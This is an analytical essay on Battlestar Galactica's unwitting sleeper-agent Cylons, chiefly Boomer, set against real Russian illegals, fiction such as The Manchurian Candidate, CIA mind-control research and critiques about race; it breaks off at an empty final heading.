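# Sleeper-agent Cylons in Battlestar Galactica (2004) and deception without self-knowledge

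## The series and its human-looking machines

*Battlestar Galactica* is an American science fiction television series about the last survivors of a human civilization and the machines that destroyed it. Ronald D. Moore developed it from a 1978 series of the same name, and he and David Eick were its executive producers. It began as a three-hour miniseries on the Sci Fi Channel on 8 and 9 December 2003. Four seasons followed, and the last episode aired on 20 March 2009. In Moore's version, some of the machines, called Cylons, look exactly like people and live among them, and a few believe they are human. The best known of these is a young pilot, Sharon Valerii, known by her call sign, Boomer. She serves aboard the warship Galactica, unknowingly sabotages it, and shoots its commander at the end of the first season.

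The producers used Boomer's condition to advertise the show. The tagline includes the sentence "Some are programmed to think they are Human." *You are a Toaster*, an analysis of how the series sorts humans from machines, reprints it. The paper's title is an insult that human characters use for Cylons.

### Revolt, armistice and flight

The human characters come from the Twelve Colonies, planets where people watch television, follow professional sports and wear ties. In *Battlestar Galactica Series Bible*, his guide for the show's writers, Moore (2003) traced the Cylons back to simple robots on these planets. The Colonials used them for dangerous work such as mining, and later as soldiers. The robots grew faster and cleverer until they became self-aware, and then they rebelled.

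In the war that followed, each side came to believe it could survive only by annihilating the other. The Cylons found ways into the Colonials' computers and networks, so the Colonials removed their machines' ability to exchange data. This led to the battlestar, a huge carrier whose computers were not networked and were about as advanced as an Apple II, with the crew doing most of the thinking. Under an armistice, the Cylons finally left for a world of their own. Both sides agreed to send envoys to a station in deep space, but after a few exchanges the Cylons stopped coming, and for forty years only the human envoy turned up.

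The miniseries opens as the Cylons return and attack all twelve planets with nuclear weapons, killing billions of people. The Colonial fleet can do almost nothing because Number Six, a Cylon in the form of a woman, has already sabotaged its defences. She had seduced a celebrated scientist, Gaius Baltar, who gave her access to the defence network thinking he was helping her with a contract bid, and she used it to plant malicious software. Galactica, which was about to become a museum, survives because it is old and its computers were never networked. It gathers a fleet of civilian ships with some 50,000 people aboard and flees the pursuing Cylons in search of a half-legendary planet named Earth. Laura Roslin, the secretary of education and forty-third in the line of succession, becomes president.

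In the first war, the Cylons infiltrated the Colonials' computers. Forty years later, Cylons who looked human lived among the Colonials as lovers, colleagues and crew members, and stand-alone computers offered no protection against them.

### Models, copies and downloading

Many Cylons are still metal soldiers, called Centurions, that anyone can recognize. Humanoid Cylons are machine-made people who are outwardly indistinguishable from humans, and they come in twelve models. In Moore's series bible, the Cylons chose the twelve forms themselves, each to preserve something in the human body or personality that they thought worth keeping. The writers later gave the human forms a different origin.

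A model is a design with one face, one body and one general temperament, and a copy is an individual built to that design. Many copies of the same model can be alive at once in different places. Seven of the models have copies like this, and they are numbered One to Eight, skipping Seven. The other five, called the Final Five, are a special case. Copies start out alike but become different as each lives its own life. Boomer and another woman, later known as Athena, are both Number Eights, played by Grace Park. By the end of the series, the two are on opposite sides of the war.

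When a humanoid Cylon's body dies, a transmission carries the mind, with its memories and personality, to a ship that stores spare bodies of each model, and the same individual wakes up in a new one. The characters call this downloading. A Cylon who dies too far from such a ship is gone for good. Moore reasoned that a society that keeps a network running to receive minds, and a body ready for every member, must value life enormously and must also have "an almost pathological fear of true, final, mortal death". A crew that kills a Cylon spy within range therefore sends the spy back to the Cylons with everything he or she has learned.

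Humans cannot identify these Cylons by sight. Their bodies are biological. They bleed, feel pain and pass ordinary medical tests, and one of them, Athena, has a child with a human man. The differences are internal and show only in unusual circumstances. When Galactica stops for supplies at a munitions depot after the attack, its commander meets an arms dealer named Leoben Conoy. The radiation around the depot is harmless to humans but makes Leoben ill, and the commander concludes that he is a Cylon.

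More often, a duplicate gives a Cylon away. A priest named John Cavil counsels the crew until a second man with the same face arrives among a group of refugees. Once the humans know a face, they can look for it everywhere. After a suicide bombing aboard Galactica, Roslin circulates photographs of the two models identified so far, but these don't help expose a Cylon whose face has turned up only once.

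Baltar, anxious to hide his own part in the catastrophe, accuses a public relations man named Aaron Doral of being a Cylon agent without any evidence. Doral protests, but the crew maroon him at the depot anyway. Baltar turns out to be right, but the protest could not have helped anyone decide, because an innocent man, a lying Cylon, and a Cylon who did not know what he was would all have made it.

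Viewers also learn from a duplicate that Boomer is a Cylon. In the closing scene of the miniseries, a party of Cylons comes to collect Doral, and one of them has Boomer's face. Boomer herself is far away aboard Galactica, so viewers begin the first season knowing what she is while she does not.

### The people around her

William Adama commands Galactica. He flew fighters at the end of the first Cylon war, his father was a civil-liberties lawyer, and he is something like a father to Boomer. His second-in-command, Saul Tigh, is a hard-drinking veteran he met when both were out-of-work pilots on a merchant ship. Galen Tyrol, "the Chief", runs the deck crew that maintains the fighters and is secretly Boomer's lover. Late in the series, Tigh and Tyrol discover that they too are Cylons. Cally Henderson, a young deckhand on Tyrol's crew, kills Boomer in revenge for the attack on Adama and later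 marries Tyrol.

Boomer flies Baltar to the fleet. She lands on Caprica, the capital planet, during the attack, and her crewmate Karl "Helo" Agathon gives up his seat so that the famous scientist can escape. Boomer does not know that she is a Cylon. Baltar let the Cylons in without knowing it, but by the time Roslin makes him an adviser on how to fight them, he is fully aware of what he has to hide.

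Athena first appears on Caprica, where she finds the stranded Helo, poses as Boomer, and then falls in love with him. Cavil, the priest, is a Number One. He despises humans, manipulates other Cylons as freely as he does people, and comes to lead the faction that wants humanity gone.

### Why Moore and Eick made the machines look human

Shortly before the fourth season began in April 2008, three law professors, Solove, Desai and Hoffman, interviewed Moore and Eick for the blog Concurring Opinions. In *Battlestar Galactica Interview*, Desai said that Boomer's implanted memories reminded him of Rachael in *Blade Runner*, the 1982 film in which a manufactured woman believes another person's childhood memories are her own. Moore pretended never to have heard of the film, then said that it was very influential and had "figured into our discussions from Day 1". Eick added that the film's detective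 hero is artificial too.

Moore said that giving the Cylons human bodies raised what he came to see as the real subject of the show, which is what it means to be a person. The Cylons say they have souls, and he asked who could deny it. Most of his questions concern how humans ought to regard Cylons, but one is about self-knowledge, or how you would know whether you were human or Cylon. He had been considering that problem from the beginning. In the series bible, he wondered how Number Six could judge whether what she feels for Baltar is love or "a digital copy", and then asked how any of us could know.

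Moore also explained the order in which the miniseries reveals its information. For most of it, the Cylons are a faceless enemy who come from outside and kill, though Six complicates this a little because she wants to be loved and believes in God. Then comes what Moore called the punch, when Sharon (Boomer), whom the audience has come to know and love, turns out to be a Cylon. The scene works in large part because Boomer, unlike Six with Baltar, had not been acting a part, so viewers who look back over her earlier behaviour will not find a moment when she was pretending.

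In the first part of the interview, Solove and colleagues asked about torture, and Moore's answer bears on deception more directly than he may have intended. He was discussing an episode in which the pilot Kara Thrace interrogates a captured copy of Leoben who claims to have hidden a nuclear bomb in the fleet. Adama has told her to remember that Leoben is a machine. Moore said that while the prisoner screamed and bled, she would have to keep telling herself that this was only a very good piece of software, "designed to fool me into believing it's human". She is drawn into a human connection with him anyway. Eick recalled that the network objected to the harsher drafts of the script, and that he and Moore found themselves replying with Thrace's own argument, that Leoben was not a person and so there was no problem. They wanted the audience to feel the same discomfort as the network.

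In Thrace's view, the human-looking Cylons are designed to fool people. Leoben complicates this because he knows he is a Cylon and may also be choosing to lie about the bomb, so any false belief Thrace forms could come from his design or from his own lies. Boomer does not know she is a Cylon, so when people are misled about what she is, the only source is her design, which was in place before she said anything.

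If Moore's account of the later seasons is accurate, though, Thrace's view cannot be quite right. He told Solove and colleagues that the writers came to treat the Cylons as "human in all but name". Adama at first distinguishes sharply between "us" and "them", but he comes to accept Athena as one of "us" over a year of visiting her jail cell to sit and talk with her. Most of these visits happen off camera, which Moore admitted was a bit of a cheat. Moore doubted that Adama would extend the same acceptance to the Cylons as a nation, because it would imply too much about the war he was fighting. Roslin has to keep thinking of them as machines, because otherwise she could not contemplate wiping them out.

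A device that gives a false reading is faulty or rigged, but it is not lying. Boomer can be lying, mistaken or sincere only if she has beliefs, and the series treats her as having them. Her grief and her loyalty to Adama are as real in the story as anyone else's, but she wrongly believes she is human.

### Two kinds of agent

A sleeper agent is planted among the other side's people and lives an ordinary life there until called to act. In spy fiction, such agents usually remember who sent them. The series has agents of this kind, but it also has some who don't know they are Cylons.

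A knowing infiltrator hides an identity or aim they are aware of. Number Six is one when she sleeps with Baltar for his access codes, and so is Cavil when he hears the crew's troubles as their priest. Athena is one on Caprica while she lets Helo think she is Boomer. Each has to keep a true story separate from a cover story. An unwitting sleeper is a sleeper agent who does not know their mission or true identity. At the start of the series, Boomer knows neither and believes her cover story.

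When Boomer tells a shipmate that she is human, the statement is false, but she believes it and has no wish to mislead her friend. The shipmate accepts it and lets her near the weapons lockers and the fuel. The shipmate is in exactly as much danger as if Number Six had told the same lie, and the Cylons gain just as much.

Boomer believes what she says, so whether she deceives the crew depends on what counts as deception. If it depends on what the speaker believes and intends, she deceives nobody, and someone else must be responsible for the crew's false belief. If it depends on what her makers built her to do, she deceives everyone she meets, and she was the first person deceived.

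## From the spy who knows to the agent who does not

A sleeper agent has a hidden allegiance or mission, does little or nothing about it for a period (often years), and then becomes active, usually on a signal from whoever sent them. According to the glossary of spy terms in the International Spy Museum's *Language of Espionage*, sleepers become active only when a hostile situation develops. A mole also has a hidden allegiance, but takes a job inside an intelligence agency to get at its secrets and need not lie dormant.

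None of this requires the agent to be ignorant of anything. Ignorance is a separate, fourth condition, and people can meet it without being agents. It also comes in degrees. Someone may know who they are but not that they have a mission, or may be wrong about both, as Boomer is.

### Real sleepers know who they are

On 27 June 2010, the FBI arrested ten people whom Russia's foreign intelligence service had sent to the United States. Police in Cyprus arrested an eleventh. The spy trade calls such people illegals, meaning agents who enter a country under new identities and without diplomatic protection. Several lived as suburban couples with children. Donald Heathfield and Tracey Foley of Cambridge, Massachusetts, were really Andrei Bezrukov and Elena Vavilova, who had taken the names of Canadians who died as infants. The ten pleaded guilty to acting as unregistered agents of a foreign government,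 and on 9 July the United States exchanged them for four prisoners held in Russia.

Each illegal had what spies call a legend, a false life story that the agent memorized and backed up with documents, knowing it was false. In one message that the FBI decoded, Moscow reminded a couple in New Jersey that their education, bank accounts, car and house all served one goal, to get to know people in policymaking circles and report back. Such a reminder is useful only to someone who already knows they are a spy. The message also shows that these agents were less dormant than the word "sleeper" suggests, since Moscow expected regular reports from them.

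An agent who knows he is a spy can also change his mind. The KGB sent an East German to the United States in 1978 as "Jack Barsky", a name taken from a dead boy. When it ordered him home ten years later, he had a small daughter and decided to stay. The FBI arrested him in 1997, and he quickly confessed and told its agents about his training. For a spymaster, the main attraction of an unwitting sleeper, at least on paper, is that he cannot confess to being a spy or refuse orders he does not know he is obeying.

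Real intelligence services do use people who don't know what they are doing. The Spy Museum's glossary defines a "floater" as someone used once, occasionally, "or even unknowingly" in an operation. But such people still know who they are. A man who carries a parcel without knowing what is in it knows his own name and where he grew up, and he can put the parcel down once someone tells him what it holds.

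In the 2010 case, Heathfield and Foley's two sons most resemble Boomer. They grew up believing that they belonged to an ordinary Canadian family, and have said that they learned otherwise only when the FBI came to the house. No one had to tamper with their memories, because their parents had lied to them from birth and they had no reason to doubt the story. But a false family history did not make them agents.

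### The unwitting sleeper in fiction

In Philip K. Dick's short story "Impostor" (1953), Earth is at war with aliens called the Outspacers. A security officer named Peters arrests Spence Olham, who works on a secret weapons project. Peters believes his prisoner is a robot that killed and replaced the real Olham, and that a bomb inside it will explode when it speaks a certain phrase. He says the robot would not know this, because the Outspacers gave it Olham's memories as well as his appearance.

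Olham is certain that Peters has made a mistake. He escapes and goes looking for the robot's ship, believing it crashed before the robot could reach him. He finds a wrecked ship with a body in it, and for a moment he convinces even Peters. Then one of the men sees that the metal in the corpse's chest is a knife. The body is the real Olham. The robot begins to say aloud that he must then be the robot, and those words set off the bomb.

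Dick made the bomb go off when Olham discovers what he is. Olham's ignorance keeps it from exploding too soon, and he never gets the chance to act as a knowing infiltrator or to warn anyone. He reasons quite well and means everything he says in his own defence, but his defence is no better as evidence than Doral's protest aboard Galactica.

Richard Condon used a different mechanism in his novel *The Manchurian Candidate* (1959). Chinese and Soviet specialists capture an American patrol in Korea and take the men to Manchuria, where a psychologist named Yen Lo conditions Sergeant Raymond Shaw to obey orders and then forget them. To demonstrate the conditioning, Yen Lo has Shaw kill two members of the patrol in front of an audience. He also gives the survivors a false memory that Shaw saved their lives, and Shaw receives the Medal of Honor when he returns home.

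When someone suggests that Shaw pass the time with a game of solitaire, he plays until he turns up the queen of diamonds, and then he does whatever he is told next. His American controller is his mother, who wants him to shoot a presidential nominee so that her husband, a senator, can take the nominee's place. In John Frankenheimer's 1962 film The Manchurian Candidate, Yen Lo explains that Shaw must forget what he has done because a man who feels neither guilt nor fear about his actions cannot give himself away.

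The conditioning has an obvious weakness because anyone can trigger it with a playing card. While playing solitaire in a bar, Shaw overhears a stranger telling someone to go jump in a lake, and does so himself. Later his old commander, Marco, works out the system and uses the queen of diamonds to get at what Yen Lo has hidden. Shaw's conscious loyalties play no part in his obedience, and he works for his mother and the senator's plan even though he loathes them both.

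Shaw is wrong about much less than Olham is. He really is Raymond Shaw, and his childhood happened, but he does not know what other people have made him do or can make him do next.

*Telefon*, Don Siegel's 1977 film of a novel by Walter Wager, adds a false identity. During the worst years of the Cold War, the KGB hypnotizes agents into believing they are ordinary Americans and plants them across the United States, each with a target to sabotage if war comes. A caller triggers an agent by telephone, reciting lines from Robert Frost's poem "Stopping by Woods on a Snowy Evening" and then the agent's real first name. War never comes, and relations improve. Then an embittered KGB man steals the list of agents and starts making the calls, and the agents set off to destroy their targets, some of which no longer matter.

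Moscow has to send an officer to stop him because it cannot call off agents who do not know there is a plan. Barsky's handlers lost control of him because he knew too much about his situation, whereas the handlers in *Telefon* lose control because their agents know nothing and so will obey anyone who has the poem.

### What the CIA tried to find out

While Dick and Condon were writing, the CIA was secretly investigating the same possibility. Its officers had seen American prisoners in Korea make false confessions and feared that the Communists had found a way to control minds. ARTICHOKE, a programme that took that name in 1951, used drugs and hypnosis in interrogation. MKUltra, which CIA director Allen Dulles approved in April 1953, paid for much broader research, and its staff gave LSD to people without telling them.

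John Marks, a former State Department officer, based his history *The Search for the "Manchurian Candidate"* (1979) on thousands of pages of CIA documents he had obtained. In a memo from January 1952, the agency asked whether it could control a person so completely that he would do its bidding against his will, and even against self-preservation. Two years later, an ARTICHOKE team considered whether someone could be made to attempt an assassination involuntarily, which it called a hypothetical problem. The plan was to slip a drug into the man's drink at a party and then work on him. The team thought it probably could not be done, since he would not be a willing subject and they would have little or no physical control over him, but they were prepared to try if headquarters told them to.

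Marks describes an experiment from February 1954 in which Morse Allen, who ran much of the ARTICHOKE work, hypnotized two secretaries. He told the first to stay asleep, and told the second that she would be angry enough to kill her friend if she could not wake her. He had left an unloaded pistol nearby. The second woman, who had said earlier that she was afraid of guns, picked it up and pulled the trigger. Afterwards she seemed to remember nothing, and denied that she would ever shoot anyone.

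This sounds like Raymond Shaw, but Allen did not think he had shown much. The woman was a volunteer in a CIA office, taking orders from a man she had good reason to trust, and she may well have assumed he would not let her hurt anybody.

The psychologists Martin Orne and Frederick Evans later produced good evidence for Allen's doubt. In a study published in 1965, they asked six hypnotized people to do things that looked dangerous, such as picking up a venomous snake or throwing acid at an assistant. Five complied, as did all six people in a second group who were only pretending to be hypnotized. Trust in the experimenters would therefore have been enough to explain the behaviour without hypnosis.

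By the early 1960s, CIA officers wanted to hypnotize people quickly without their knowledge, make them permanently forget it, and leave them with an instruction that would still work later. An unwitting sleeper would need at least these three things. Marks found no document showing that the officers had achieved lasting amnesia or a lasting instruction. The CIA psychologist John Gittinger told the Senate in 1977 that his colleagues had concluded by about 1962 that brainwashing by exotic means did not exist. He complained that the film of *The Manchurian Candidate* had set them back by making something impossible look plausible.

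The record is incomplete because CIA director Richard Helms ordered the MKUltra files destroyed in 1973, but the surviving documents contain no evidence that the agency ever produced an unwitting sleeper like those in Dick's and Condon's fiction. Condon's assassin needed only amnesia and a trigger, while Boomer needs memories of a whole childhood that never happened, which is even further from anything the CIA is known to have tried.

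### Why the figure came back after September 2001

The men who hijacked four airliners on 11 September 2001 had lived in the United States for months, some for more than a year, renting apartments and taking flying lessons. Afterwards, "sleeper cell" became an everyday phrase. The so-called Detroit sleeper cell case shows how easily ordinary behaviour could look sinister. Federal prosecutors treated a holiday video that included Disneyland as a survey of targets, and in 2003 a jury convicted two men of terrorism-related charges. A judge threw out those convictions the next year, at the government's request, because prosecutors had withheld evidence.

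Hollywood also brought back the hidden enemy. Jonathan Demme remade *The Manchurian Candidate* in 2004 with a patrol from the 1991 Gulf War and a corporation in place of the Communists, and Showtime began the drama *Sleeper Cell* in 2005. The studio approached Moore about remaking *Battlestar Galactica* only months after the September 11 attacks, according to *Creativity Within Constraints* (Adams, 2015), a thesis based on interviews with people who made the series. *Time* magazine, quoted in the introduction to Solove and colleagues' interview, called the remake "a ripping sci-fi allegory of the war on terror" and listed sleeper cells among the parallels.

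Moore said the early episodes reflected how readily Americans had gone along with what their government asked after the attacks. He was answering a question about "Litmus", in which a tribunal hunts for Cylon collaborators after the suicide bombing. Eick was more cautious about such parallels. He said they did not take stories from the headlines but could not avoid what was "creeping into our culture".

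Andréolle, in *Echoes of the "War on Terror" and Post 9-11 Culture*, goes further, treating the attacks as the centre of the show's many references to war. Her best evidence is the general problem of an enemy who wears no uniform, which Americans had also faced in Vietnam. One of her weaker parallels compares pictures of Saddam Hussein's supposed look-alikes with copies of Number Eight, but the doubles were meant to protect one man, whereas every copy of Number Eight is a Cylon. She also reports that Moore, asked whether the show was specifically about the attacks, pointed instead to Vichy France, Vietnam, the West Bank and other occupations.

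The allegory also weakens the story. *Dear Ronald D. Moore* (2005), a blog post written during the show's second season, grants that human-looking Cylons "make perfect sense" as stand-ins for America's enemies. But the blogger thinks they make no sense simply as characters, and wonders why none of the humans asks how a machine with biological organs can transmit its mind or have a child.

The September 11 attacks explain the return of the hidden enemy much better than they explain an enemy who does not know what she is, since the hijackers knew why they were taking flying lessons. Moore drew Boomer's ignorance from an older source, *Blade Runner*, and from an interest in self-knowledge that did not come from the news. The new climate added an audience ready to believe that a friendly colleague might be on the other side.

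### Boomer and stereotypes of Asian Americans

Grace Park, who plays all the Number Eights, is Korean Canadian. *Racism Is a Reboot* (The Rumpus, 2020) points out that the Eights are the only East Asians on the show. Critics have therefore asked what it means for the most prominent unwitting enemy agent to have an Asian face. Two old stereotypes come up repeatedly in their answers, the "yellow peril" (the fear of Asians as an invading mass) and the "model minority" (the hard-working immigrant who fits in and causes no trouble).

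Juliana Hu Pegues, in *Miss Cylon* (2008), connects the two stereotypes with what the two main Eights know. Boomer, who sincerely believes she belongs on Galactica, first appears as the model minority, while Athena, who sets out to deceive Helo, fits the yellow peril. But Pegues also calls Boomer "the epitome of yellow peril", as the essayist in The Rumpus notes. That description makes sense once Boomer shoots Adama, which reveals that the model officer was the enemy's weapon all along.

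General John DeWitt reasoned this way in February 1942, when he recommended removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. He treated the absence of any sabotage so far as a sign that it was coming. A sleeper would behave well until the signal came, so nothing suspects do can clear them. The unwitting sleeper makes this worse, because a loyal person suspected of being an ordinary sleeper can at least be sure of her own loyalty, and Boomer cannot.

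Pegues draws much of her evidence from the plot. She compares the Eights' story with *Madame Butterfly* and with *Miss Saigon*, the musical that moves Puccini's opera to the Vietnam War. In both, an Asian woman has a child with an American serviceman and kills herself so that the child can have a life in America. Athena also has a child with a serviceman, but the human authorities fake the baby's death and give her to another mother. When Athena learns that the child is alive on a Cylon ship, she has Helo shoot her so that she can download there and bring the girl home. Pegues reads this as a reversal of the suicide in *Miss Saigon*, because Athena dies to get her child back.

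Eve Bennett's *Techno-butterfly* (2012) relies more on what viewers see. Her main example is the scene late in the first season when Boomer boards a Cylon ship and meets a crowd of naked women who all have her face. Bennett connects the crowd with the idea that East Asians are all alike, and the nakedness with the way Western media eroticize Asian women, since other Cylons usually appear clothed. She connects Boomer's hidden orders with a picture of East Asians as conformist and robotic, with motives nobody can understand in human terms. But she also finds that the show sometimes departs from the stereotype. Athena argues with her husband and speaks her mind, unlike the submissive heroine of *Madame Butterfly*.

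Media scholars on the website MediaCommons discussed a second-season scene in which an Eight cuts open her own arm and plugs a cable into it to save Galactica from a computer virus. The scholar who chose the clip asks whether it encourages an image of Asians as good with computers but bad at being loyal citizens. One reply gives the writers more credit, pointing out that Sharon has to keep proving that she belongs even though she remembers always having belonged, and that the show lets her complain about it. Another contributor quotes Park, who compared the character's position with that of immigrants' children: "In one way, this is my home. But I'm not white."

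Pegues extends the argument to the suspicion of Arabs and other people from the Middle East after September 2001, citing how the humans treat their prisoners. The crew of another battlestar, Pegasus, beat and rape a captive Number Six, while the Number Eight in Galactica's brig fares better. Pegues likens Pegasus to Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq whose abuses became a public scandal, and Galactica to Guantanamo, where less of what happened was visible. On this reading, the better treatment of the Number Eight does not show that Galactica fights a more humane war.

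Bennett's argument concerns what is on the screen, so the intentions of the show's makers do not answer it. They did not set out to tell a story about an Asian woman. The human characters never treat skin colour as a difference between people, and Adams notes that the stories about race are all told through the conflict between humans and Cylons. A better reply to Bennett is that most of the Cylon models are white and also come in identical copies. Tigh and Tyrol are also unwitting Cylons, and both are white men. Bennett's case is therefore strongest for the first season, when Boomer is the only crew member viewers know to be an unwitting Cylon.

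Some of these critics also treat the two women as one. Andréolle writes of a single character who tries to assassinate Adama and later gives birth to the child, and the opening note on MediaCommons attributes both the shooting and the cable to the same Sharon. In fact, Boomer shot Adama, while Athena had the baby and cut open her arm for the cable. The mistake matters a good deal for a question about deception, because only Athena knew that she was lying, though it may not matter much to a critic of stereotypes, since the two women look identical and the same actress plays both.

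## How Boomer's hidden programming works

Boomer, too, had once known what she was, at least in Moore's first plan for her. His series bible is dated 17 December 2003, eight days after the miniseries finished airing. Work on the first season had not yet begun in earnest, according to The Wertzone's *BATTLESTAR GALACTICA series bible online* (2011), and Moore had plotted only some of the later storylines. The bible is therefore good evidence of his plans for Boomer at the time, but weaker evidence of what she became on screen.

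### A childhood on Troy

Moore opened Boomer's biography with her earliest memory, of crawling across the artificial grass in her backyard towards the family cat, Mr. Perkles. She remembers it vividly and sometimes dreams about it, but Moore added that the memory is "completely fake".

As far as Boomer knows, she grew up on Troy, a small, barren mining world at the edge of the Colonies. Her father was a middle manager at the mine, her mother was a homemaker, and she had two younger brothers. She wanted a bigger life, so she applied to the military academy, did well in the entrance exams, and boarded a transport to Caprica for her interview. She fell asleep on the way. When she woke, she heard that explosions had torn open the domes that kept out Troy's poisonous air, killing all of the more than 200,000 people there. Investigators later blamed a huge pocket of methane that the mining had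 ignited.

A disaster like the one on Troy is useful to a spymaster because it makes an agent's cover story hard to check and wins the agent sympathy. Investigators would normally talk to a candidate's teachers and neighbours, but Boomer's would all have lived on Troy, so the academy admitted her on her exam results alone. When depression and nightmares lowered her grades, her instructors overlooked it because they wanted the last survivor of Troy to graduate, and flight school later took her ahead of better candidates. The Russian illegals relied on documents and a well-rehearsed legend, while Boomer had everyone's sympathy and believed her own story.

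According to Moore, Boomer slipped onto the transport just before it left Troy, "fully aware of her mission and her nature". When she woke from her nap, her cover program took hold, and from then on she believed that she was a normal human being with a tragic past. The cover program is whatever gives her the false memories and keeps the true ones from her. Everything after the nap really happened, including her struggle through flight school and her friendship with Helo. Moore called Tyrol "quite literally, her first true love", since any earlier boyfriend would have been a false memory, like the cat.

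The academy had exam results for Boomer before the transport left, but Moore did not explain whether she had taken the exams herself, knowing why, or whether someone had forged them. He also did not write that the Cylons blew up Troy, although it would be a remarkable coincidence if their agent had just happened to leave in time. Battlestar Wiki's *Flesh and Bone*, an episode page in a fan-written encyclopedia of the show, still lists the cause of the disaster among its unanswered questions. The biography in Battlestar Wiki's *Sharon Valerii* also differs slightly from the bible, with one sibling instead of two and two years aboard Galactica instead of almost one, but these differences don't affect how the cover works.

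Moore planned for Boomer to discover her identity gradually during the first season. She would notice gaps in her memory, when she seemed to have gone somewhere and done something she could not recall. She would find clues to what she was, fight them "on an intuitive level", and try instead to make a family with Tyrol and a boy named Boxey. Elsewhere in the series bible, Moore listed mind control and evil twins among the clichés that the show would avoid. Boomer's story comes close to both, though for most of the first season nobody seems to be giving her orders.

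### From the water tanks to the brig

Grace Park learned that her character was a Cylon by reading the script. Lapin-Bertone's *Grace Park was just as shocked as fans to learn Boomer was a Cylon* reports that Park told a convention audience in 2025 that she had thought it was a mistake. By "Water", the second episode of the first season, Boomer has much more reason to be confused than Park did.

At the start of the episode, Boomer regains awareness in an equipment room on the flight deck, sitting in a soaking wet flight suit. She opens the bag that holds her uniform and finds explosives and detonators in it. After drying off and changing, she checks a small-arms locker and discovers that another six detonators are missing. She has also lost track of time. When she wishes Cally a good evening, Cally tells her it is early morning.

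Boomer goes to Tyrol, who decides that someone must be trying to frame her. Soon afterwards, explosions rip open Galactica's water tanks, and the ship loses more than 60 per cent of its water. Some 16,000 people in the fleet depend on that supply. Tyrol tells the inquiry about the stolen explosives but protects Boomer, saying that security and record-keeping have been so poor that nobody is likely to find out who took them.

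Adama sends Raptors, the small scout ships that Boomer flies, to look for water in nearby star systems. Boomer finds some but struggles to report it. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Water*, her "Cylon sleeper personality" is trying to set off explosives strapped to her seat as she tries to speak. She manages to report the water, and the crew welcome her back as a hero. Afterwards she has Tyrol check the seat, and he finds the explosives.

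The cockpit scene is harder to explain than the equipment room scene, in which Boomer wakes up after the work is over. In the Raptor she is awake and at odds with herself, and afterwards she can tell Tyrol where to look. Park described the part as a struggle between "her programming and her human side".

Moore had planned for Boomer to realize more slowly that something was wrong, but while writing "Water" he decided to put her and Tyrol in a crisis immediately. Boomer could have attributed a few memory gaps to exhaustion, but in "Water" she holds the explosives in her own hands. For the rest of the season, she has serious reason to wonder whether what she tells people about herself is true.

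In "Litmus", four episodes later, a copy of Aaron Doral gets aboard and blows himself up with a bomb made from Galactica's munitions. He kills three people and nearly kills Adama and Tigh. The ship's head of security, Sergeant Hadrian, learns that someone left a hatch to the weapons locker open. At the time, Boomer and Tyrol were meeting in secret, against Tigh's orders, and Boomer had come through that hatch to avoid being seen.

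When Hadrian questions her, Boomer says that the affair is over and that she has no idea where Tyrol was during the bombing. Both statements are ordinary lies, because she knows the truth and chooses her words to make the board believe something else. Boomer can deceive people on purpose, but she is not doing so when she tells them that she comes from Troy.

To protect Tyrol, a young deckhand named Socinus confesses to leaving the hatch open, and Adama keeps him in the brig. Tyrol ends his relationship with Boomer out of guilt, then asks her whether she left the hatch open. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Litmus*, she refuses to answer.

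There is little evidence that the hatch was her second act of sabotage. A pilot hurrying to meet her boyfriend might well forget to close a door, and the wiki's biography says only that she possibly helped Doral. Her silence could mean that she is hiding something, that she is hurt Tyrol asked, or that she has stopped trusting her own memory after "Water".

In the next episode, "Six Degrees of Separation", Boomer has two more reasons to worry. First, she feels attached to a captured Raider, a Cylon fighter with a living creature in place of a pilot, and gives useful advice on how to study it. Then she finds the word "Cylon" written on the mirror in her locker. No one admits to writing it, but many of her shipmates might have suspected her, because Hadrian had just questioned her in front of a board of inquiry.

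"Flesh and Bone" takes place within a day of this. Boomer visits the Raider again and hums to it, as if to comfort it. When Tyrol tells her that her advice has helped and asks how she thought of it, she says it's because she is a Cylon. He doesn't find this funny. Later she goes to Baltar's laboratory and demands that he test her.

Baltar has built a machine that identifies Cylons from a blood sample, and within a couple of minutes it shows that Boomer is one. He is terrified of what she might do if he tells her, so he shows her a false result identifying her as human. Bradley Thompson, one of the show's writers, explained that Baltar cannot be sure whether Cylons share information, and if they do, exposing Boomer might endanger him. Battlestar Wiki quotes Thompson as saying that Baltar would leave things alone until he could safely deal with them.

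In the series bible, Moore had planned for the Cylon detector to be a "complete hoax" that Baltar would use to get rid of his enemies. The writers made it work instead, which changed Boomer's story as well as Baltar's. When Boomer takes the test, it correctly identifies her as a Cylon, but Baltar deliberately hides the result and she leaves believing she is human. He is the first human to keep her ignorant of what she is, as the Cylons already had.

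The two-part season finale, "Kobol's Last Gleaming", opens with Boomer holding a gun in her mouth, unable to fire. She tries again later, and Baltar walks in on her. In his commentary on the episode, which a fan transcribed for Battlestar Wiki's *Podcast:Kobol's Last Gleaming, Part I*, Moore described Baltar as seeing a dangerous Cylon who "doesn't get that she's a Cylon" and is obviously thinking of killing herself. Baltar encourages her to do it, kisses her and leaves. She pulls the trigger but only wounds herself in the cheek.

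Boomer's friends think the shooting was an accident. Moore recalled a cut scene in which Adama's son Lee shouts at her for not checking whether there was a round in the chamber, and she can only apologize. Here, as in "Litmus", she lets people believe something she knows is false, and she can hide her despair because she is aware of it.

In the second part, Adama sends her and another officer, Margaret Edmondson, to fly a nuclear warhead into a basestar, a large Cylon warship, using a captured transponder to pass as Cylons. The warhead won't release from the Raptor after they land, so Boomer gets out, and a dozen women with her face come to meet her. She returns to the Raptor and escapes just before the explosion destroys the basestar. As Adama congratulates her in Galactica's command centre, she shoots him in the chest.

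The sight of the copies is the obvious candidate for a trigger, like the queen of diamonds for Shaw. The wiki's biography qualifies this with "apparently", which seems right because the trigger would have had to work slowly. Boomer destroys the basestar after seeing the copies and shoots Adama only once she is home. A loyal Cylon would presumably have tried to save the basestar. But if Boomer was programmed only to kill Adama, her programming would not have made her interfere with the mission, and a hero's welcome brought her within easy range of him.

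Tigh locks Boomer up and questions her at gunpoint. She tells him nothing and asks him to shoot her. Tigh also puts Tyrol in her cell on suspicion of being a Cylon. In "Resistance", Baltar comes for a blood sample and injects Tyrol with a poison that will kill him within seconds. He offers Tyrol the antidote if Boomer tells him how many Cylons are in the fleet. She says she doesn't know. When Tyrol is about to die, she says there are eight, and Baltar saves him. Cally kills her soon afterwards.

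Baltar's test probably could not distinguish a prisoner who knew the answer from one who didn't. Tyrol was dying in front of Boomer, and Baltar had made it clear that a number would save him, so she had just as much reason to give one if she knew nothing. The number she gave, eight, is also the number of her own model. Viewers could still reasonably hear her answer as a confession and conclude that the knowledge had been in her head all along.

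### Cavil and the wooden elephant

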